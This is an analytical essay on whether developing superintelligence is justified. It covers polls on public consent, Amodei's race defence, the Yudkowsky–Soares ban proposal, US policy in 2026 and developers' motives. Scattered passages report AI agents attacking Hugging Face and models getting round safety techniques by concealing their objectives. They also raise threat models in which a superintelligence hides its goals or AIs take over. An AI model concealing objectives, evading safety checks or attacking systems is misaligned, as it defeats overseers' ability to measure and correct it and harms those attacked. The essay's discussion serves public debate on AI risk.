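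In this poll, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this included 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible.

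Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), that figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". It therefore counts people who were unsure or would leave development to the market as opponents of a race.

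Later polls asked different questions. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives that poll's results on the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

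| Poll of Americans | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once it is controllable and safe; 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
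| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, in Elbalad News | What should happen to powerful AI while people assess its safety? | 30% pause; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

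The AI Policy Institute's results show that support for a temporary ban depends heavily on the alternative. The same ban wins easily against no regulation but loses badly to safety standards, so campaigners on either side can truthfully claim a majority. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but not stop it. Questions about superintelligence in particular draw more opposition. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building it.

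People may also oppose AI for reasons other than extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A guaranteed income might persuade people who mainly fear for their jobs to accept superintelligence, but it would not persuade those who fear for their lives.

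Opposition also does not seem to come simply from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. They may understand the technology better than other respondents, but their jobs also depend on it.

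No poll can establish consent, because each person must give consent for herself, to a definite proposal that she is free to refuse. If 80% of respondents favoured superintelligence, the other 20% would still not have agreed. But a poll can count against a claim that people would agree if asked. On the evidence so far, American developers can't plausibly claim that their own public would approve of building superintelligence under current conditions. The institute had asked 2,000 Americans, although Aguirre said in the 2025 press release that it had asked humanity and found that humanity thought such development unacceptable.

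### Nobody consented to ageing either

The strongest reply to the demand for consent is that people never agreed to grow old and die of disease. If superintelligence could cure aging and disease, preventing its development would also cause deaths, and the people who would die have not consented. A man with a fatal illness could say that a prohibition sacrifices him for other people's safety.

Part of the answer is that consent is needed only for what people do to each other, and nobody inflicts ageing on anyone. But as Barnett pointed out, prohibiting superintelligence is also an act, and its supporters have to justify it to the people who would lose by it. If everyone had a veto over both superintelligence and its prohibition, neither could go ahead, so consent alone cannot settle the matter.

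Many people would let the sick man take an untested drug that might kill him, but few would let him put it in the city's water supply, even if that were the only way he could get it. His need gives others a strong reason to look for a safer treatment, but it does not entitle him to risk their lives.

Many people seem to accept both parts of this reasoning. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, so at least 22% held both opinions. The two are consistent, because a person can want those benefits and still want the AI made safe first.

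The comparison with the water supply weakens as the risk falls. A one in a billion chance of killing everyone means about eight expected deaths, roughly as many as occur worldwide every four seconds. If a drug in the water carried so little risk and would save millions of lives, a neighbour who insisted on her veto would be asking the sick to give up far too much for her.

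## Building because others will: the race defence and the case for a ban

Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it competes to build the most capable AI in the world. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they did not feel its leaders took safety seriously.

Amodei defended his decision to build in three essays from 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is superintelligence in all but name, and he called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that refusing to build the technology would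 deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. He gave his reasons most fully in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Put as premises, they come to this:

1. If Anthropic stopped, others would still build superintelligence, and about as soon.
2. A careful company at the front makes its competitors more careful, and this lowers the danger by more than the extra competition raises it.
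3. It is right to take part in a dangerous project if taking part makes it less dangerous.
4. With enough care, the remaining danger is small enough to accept for the sake of the benefits.
5. So Anthropic is right to build.

### Whether others would build it anyway

Several companies want superintelligence, so if one withdrew, the effort would continue but might be delayed. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an article in The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a field that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and in which the rest will struggle to catch up. If so, "someone else will" is a much weaker excuse for either of them than for a company in tenth place. If the risk is 50% now and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay would lower it to 45%.

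Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state would build superintelligence first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to keep China behind, with limits on exports of advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei does (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But the larger the lead, the longer American companies could stop without losing it. And if no builder could control a superintelligence, having an American company build it would not make anyone safer.

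Belief in an inevitable AI race can be self-fulfilling, which is the complaint Amodei makes about belief in inevitable doom. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which a lawsuit later made public, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and his colleagues later came to distrust OpenAI much as Altman had distrusted Google, and founded Anthropic. Both companies were supposed to make the race safer, but they also added competitors to it. *AI eye-opener*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warned that this logic can turn a race into a collective catastrophe.

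Suppose five founders reason this way, and each new company brings superintelligence a year closer, so it arrives in five years instead of ten. With the same figures as before, the risk at launch rises from 17% to 30%. Each founder adds only two or three percentage points and may sincerely expect to offset them with better engineering, but if all five join because they think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

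### Whether a careful leader improves the rest

Amodei calls his plan for influencing competitors a "Race to the Top". Under this plan, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

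The plan has had some success. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would too. Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but says the companies have not given evaluators all of that access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei admits that the plan works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, which is a bad trade if even the most responsible company is not nearly careful enough. Amodei himself says in a footnote that a company can still influence others from second place.

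An example with invented numbers shows what Anthropic would have to establish. Suppose that careless companies alone would build superintelligence at a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful company then joins them, with a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, at a risk of 10%. Its good example lowers the others' risk to 18%, so the overall risk falls to 14.8%. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety. If this raises all the risks by more than about a third, the careful company's joining has made the world more dangerous. Nobody has good measurements of either effect.

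A careful company can also lower the danger by supporting laws that bind its competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, who says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm is imminent. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing it, though he says he would love to be wrong. Until the company backs a strong bill, its lobbying is evidence against the claim that it makes the whole industry safer.

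### Glover's bandits and Williams's chemist

A contract killer cannot excuse himself by saying that another killer would have taken the job. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each steal one bowl. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit seems to hurt anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a tiny part of a large harm is responsible for that part. The founders who each bring superintelligence a year closer resemble the bandits, except that their contributions, at two or three percentage points each, are large enough to notice.

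Glover found the excuse that someone else will do it anyway harder to dismiss when another person really would do exactly the same thing. He judged actions by their consequences, and he recommended looking for consequences that people who use the excuse overlook, such as the example a refusal sets. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for instance, the company could replace him, but his warning brought fears about AI to a much wider public.

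Bernard Williams thought that the morality of an act depends on more than its consequences. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, an unemployed chemist with young children, who hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought that this advice treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation, and that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to stop others doing.

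George would slow the research by being less eager than his replacement, whereas Anthropic is among the fastest companies in its field. Amodei also believes in the work. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medicine. Building AI is consistent with his convictions, so Williams's objection applies less to him than to employees who expect disaster. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, supports a ban. He says the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Someone who believes this can defend staying in the industry if he has a real chance of making the work safer or of warning others from inside it.

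When everyone's life is at stake, it seems self-indulgent to refuse to take part just to avoid complicity, if taking part would lower the danger. It is therefore defensible to join a dangerous project in order to make it safer. But if George relies on this defence, and takes the job only because the laboratory will exist with or without him, he should vote to close it when he gets the chance.

### Whether care can make the danger small

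Amodei objects to people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In the January essay he rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power. He says the argument rests on a vague story about incentives rather than proof, and on the assumption that a machine will pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the texts they learn from.

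He still takes the danger seriously, because a capable and poorly controlled system could become destructive for many strange reasons. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

Häggström calls Amodei's picture of his opponents a straw man. Amodei accuses "doomers" of sounding like science fiction, but it is hard to see how anyone could discuss a country of geniuses in a datacenter without sounding like science fiction. Amodei also writes that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories fail. Häggström regards this as an appeal to authority and asks for the actual reasons. That is partly unfair, since Amodei does give one reason, the finding about personalities. But that finding is no reason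 to feel safe, because a machine with many motives can still have terrible ones.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its goals and its intelligence. If it did, Anthropic might not discover the danger in time to keep Amodei's promise that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes that safe building is possible, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. According to The Tribune, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has acknowledged that the company does not yet have a way to align superintelligence. It may find one, but until it does, calling the risk "very small" expresses a hope.

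### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone whether a careful or a careless company built it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a system, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will probably acquire goals that were merely correlated with success in training. For example, humans evolved to enjoy energy-rich food because eating it helped our ancestors survive, but people now enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as far from what its makers intended, and therefore lethal.

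Their argument also depends on there being no second attempt. Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by studying its failures, as they did with aircraft. They can do the same with weak AI, but the first failure of an AI strong enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. A safety method would therefore have to work the first time on a kind of system that nobody had been able to test.

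Amodei's doubts about predictions from theory apply to this argument too. Each step is plausible but uncertain, and trained systems have surprised theorists before. That is a reason not to be nearly sure of extinction, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a system that nobody can predict could also turn out worse than expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to stop the race. Governments would gather the most powerful AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor. To be safe, the limit would be low, and keeping more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored would be a crime. The treaty would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI, which would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country refused to stop, they argue, others should be ready to destroy its data centre, by bombing it as a last resort, even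 if the country had nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to build superintelligence some day, once people understand far more than they do now. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say they are not appealing to the precautionary principle, because they consider extinction highly probable on the current path.

### How much depends on the odds

The choice between careful building and a treaty depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of leading to another disaster as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war over enforcement. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that a careless builder will cheat and succeed. The table uses invented numbers for three views of the danger from superintelligence.

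| View of the danger | Risk if a careless company builds it | Risk if a careful company builds it | Risk with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work makes it nearly safe | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Careful work helps somewhat | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Hardly anyone could control it | 98% | 95% | 14% |

On the most optimistic view, careful building is the safest choice even if a treaty is available. On the most pessimistic view, a careful company lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and almost any treaty would be better. On the middle view, a careful company does a lot of good by taking part, but a treaty would do more, so the race defence depends entirely on the claim that a treaty is impossible.

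The odds also affect how far governments may go to enforce a ban. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre is hard to defend unless a catastrophe is very likely, because the attack could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could still support inspections and limits on chips, backed by trade sanctions.

### The calls for a slower pace

In January Amodei favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. By September he thought companies had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

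He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available. He compared studying the weak models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It did not involve halting the training of new models. Altman agreed with the general idea, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow down,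 though companies could hold back what they had developed. Holding those systems back would help only if the companies could contain them.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global decisions about AI. Amodei had made that reaction more likely by asking for China's cooperation while also asking for tighter limits on its chips.

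On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes them as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks of a leading model when they begin to train it or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine such models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
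- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one.
- A model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go no further without matching safeguards.

Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours after Amodei's. They proposed a common ceiling on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's, which would rise only after safeguards had proved effective, but they gave the government no role in enforcing it.

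Critics thought that Amodei's plan would permit too much. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in it would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators might end up endorsing reckless companies. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on testing each model, though it does not apply to a fixed waiting period.

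### What the American government decided

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 22 September, telling the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He had just ordered officials to use "super intelligence" as the new name for all artificial intelligence, apparently unaware that the word has a specific meaning.

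The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty" (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements. In one respect its ban is stricter than the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, because building superintelligence later would require a new law.

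The administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order creating a process through which companies may share models with the government before releasing them. In the autumn the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Parekh counts among the steps the industry is taking on its own. The White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

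In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026)). In November the Justice Department launched a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). This second task force deals with people who misuse AI and does not address how fast companies develop it.

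By early December Congress had not passed a ban or a mandatory slowdown. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

### Whether stopping is still impossible

Amodei calls for laws to slow AI down, but in the same essay he repeats that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet both leading companies have already held back some work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after it announced its measures. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down.

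A few weeks' delay by one company is much easier than a worldwide halt lasting decades, so the pauses of 2026 do not show that a ban would last. A company can wait while it keeps its lead, but a long ban would tempt every party to cheat, and better methods would gradually make cheating easier.

Amodei's proposals are stronger evidence that a ban could begin. Parekh points out that they come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. A government with the inspectors and legal powers to do that could also refuse every licence for superintelligence. A slowdown and a ban would both require China's agreement and some way of checking that China kept to it. If Amodei thinks governments can arrange this for a slowdown, he needs a further reason to think they could not do so for a ban.

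Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would refuse, his competitors are not his real reason for building superintelligence, and he has to justify the risk by the benefits and by his confidence that he can control the technology. If he would accept, he should be trying to bring the pause about, just as George should be trying to get the weapons laboratory closed.

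## Whether developers are indifferent to future generations

According to the race defence, developers would rather not take the risk, but many of their critics doubt this. The journalist Jonathan Cook wrote in September 2026 that a tiny group's desire for "yet more power and profit" drives the race, and that the public good has nothing to do with it. Others suspect that developers care more about the machines than about the people who will have to live with them. These are claims about developers' motives, and most of what AI companies do is consistent with several motives.

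### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X, most of which appear in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on the stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As evidence that this was not a marketing stunt, he said that executives who choose mild words for the press had expressed fear to him in private.

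Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about what the company's staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about the far more capable systems that AI might soon help build. According to a blog post by paddo (2026), *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

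Coxon asked why people who believe such things keep building, and he gave explanations other than indifference to what happens to humanity. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but accept the race defence, because they think nobody else will act responsibly and they must therefore get there first.

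He was milder still in interviews. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but that no company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

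Coxon is a fairly good witness. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised more harshly. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his claim about "many" people at OpenAI is an impression. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, speaking for himself, added a less flattering motive, saying that commercial pressure was one reason companies push ahead with a technology that their own developers think could cause extinction (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

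### The charge against utilitarians

The day after Coxon resigned, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) made the stranger accusation that many people in AI development care a great deal about future beings, but not about whether those beings are human. It claims that a large fraction of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever the total view ranks best. This theory might favour giving everything to machines much happier than people, as advocates of artificial successors propose.

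The essay cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept humanity's extinction because they think machines will be morally better than us, and that another 5% or so would accept it because they think machines will be fitter to survive. Most of the other evidence concerns personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2016 Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky is now a strategist at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to another of the movement's founders. The essay also cites Michael Druggan, who left Elon Musk's company xAI after posting in favour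 of AI replacing humans, as evidence that others with his opinions keep quiet.

This evidence is weak. Critch's figures are one man's rough estimates, and even if they are right, about 85% of AI professionals hold neither opinion. A shared house or a former marriage is little indication of what someone believes, and effective altruists have done much of the warning about extinction from AI. Druggan's departure suggests that his employer did not want the association. And if silence is taken as a sign of secret agreement, nothing an AI researcher does could be evidence against the charge.

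The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, but it warns that they might risk it. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in control of everything, a utilitarian engineer who considered this a terrible waste might release AIs capable of taking over. Anyone who would do that is dangerous, whatever their philosophy.

But the total view is also the basis of Bostrom's argument that almost any useful delay is worthwhile, since a machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would prevent all the happiness a utilitarian hopes for. A utilitarian who hurries despite a 10% risk must either think that waiting would not reduce it or have failed to follow the theory to its conclusion.

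AI Frontiers also objects to a compromise that Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss, in which very happy AIs would receive 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium. But if the resources are the ten trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, 0.01% is a billion stars. A greater worry is that humans with a ten-thousandth of the resources could do little if the AIs later changed their minds.

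As a remedy, the essay recommends an ethic called Eigenism, in which people care about others according to how closely connected they are. This would certainly favour one's own daughter over a machine, but presumably also over people in the year 2300, with whom nobody alive has much connection. It is therefore an odd way to correct neglect of humanity's descendants. The essay also suggests that the American government should one day keep utilitarians from influencing AI development. That would penalise people for holding a moral theory and could exclude some of those who worry most about extinction.

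The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has a better complaint about developers who admire machines for their own sake. He told Vox that although a mathematician can prove a theorem nobody will read, a technologist has to make things for someone. He objects to treating the technology as that someone. A developer who builds superintelligence for the machine's benefit is indifferent to humanity's descendants, in the usual sense of the word.

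A few developers may be indifferent to future generations, though the stories about them are often ambiguous. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner party in Silicon Valley where the host told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about "procreating biologically", because they could upload their minds instead. This is one guest's paraphrase of an unnamed host. The remark also sounds more like a hope of living for ever than a wish to hand the world to machines, though it leaves little room for a next generation.

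### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. American law requires companies to disclose anything that might hurt investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to such risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

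Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting round safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It adds that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

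Anthropic calls developing AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in its prospectus. But it tells investors it cannot assure them it will achieve this purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu says the company is asking people to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

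A prospectus is poor evidence of whether a company cares about future generations, though it is much better evidence of what the company knows. Lawyers include such warnings so that shareholders cannot complain later that nobody told them, and a company with no conscience would have a similar reason to include them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks Anthropic plays the danger down to sound like a normal company. The warning is also given to investors, who can choose not to buy the shares, whereas someone born in 2060 has no way to avoid the risk.

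Cook disagrees with people who think the warnings are hype meant to make the product sound powerful, because the companies tried to keep their recent failures quiet, had lobbied against the kind of laws that such warnings make more likely, and seem to have frightened investors. He thinks executives give these warnings to prevent regulation and keep worried researchers from leaving. This explanation is cynical, but it implies that many researchers care about the danger, since otherwise executives wouldn't have to reassure them.

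### What developers have given up

Developers' statements about the future are mostly reassuring. Anthropic's founders tell investors that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that his parents, who wanted to improve the world, gave him a strong sense of responsibility. Such statements are easy to make, so it is more useful to look at what developers have spent on safety or given up for it.

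In July 2026 Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, were among those who signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's summary, the letter said that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competitive pressure makes it hard for one company to do this alone. The letter shows that leaders at rival companies were concerned about the pace of development. But signing it required little of them, and it asked for the option to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

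Anthropic has said safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for its total spending on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The 6% leaves out salaries, and safety research may need less computing power than other research. Even so, it looks low for a company whose head of alignment science thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

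Both companies have also delayed their plans. In September OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, and Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). Anthropic later delayed training its next model. These decisions were expensive, so they are better evidence than a letter. They are still compatible with self-interest, because a model that hacks strangers brings lawsuits and drives away customers.

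Anthropic's founders have kept unusual freedom to put humanity ahead of profit. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most major questions, and they tell investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. According to a summary attached to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. If they keep the pledge, greed explains less of what they do, although a fifth of a founder's stake in a company worth about $2 trillion is still a fortune. Their control also means that they cannot blame shareholders if they hurry.

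### Four explanations of the same conduct

Suppose a developer believes that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and keeps trying to build it. He may not care about people who live after him. He may care about them, but less the later they live. He may care about them fully and feel trapped in a race. Or he may think that superintelligence, even at this risk, is the best thing anyone could do for them. The table gives two situations in which developers with these different views would behave differently.

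| Explanation | If all his competitors verifiably stopped | If his machine might kill people, but not before 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| He does not care about later people | Continues if he expects to gain by it | Does nothing unless the law makes him |
| He discounts them | Waits if that protects people alive now or soon | Spends a little |
| He feels trapped | Stops | Spends as much as on an equal danger today, if the race allows it |
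| He thinks it is best for them | Continues, unless waiting would make success more likely | Spends as much as on an equal danger today |

Discounting greatly reduces the weight given to a danger in 2150. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a death today, and everything after the next hundred years makes up only about 5% of the value of the whole future. A developer who thinks this way can sincerely care about his grandchildren while giving almost no weight to the rest of humanity's future.

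Developers' concern for later people is hard to test, because almost everything that protects people in 2150 from superintelligence also protects people in 2030. Many developers expect the danger within ten years, and it would kill them too, along with their friends and any children they have. So indifference to future generations cannot by itself explain why they continue building it, since a completely selfish person also wants to survive the decade. Such a person might still want to hurry if he hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing in time for him, as it might in Bostrom's model.

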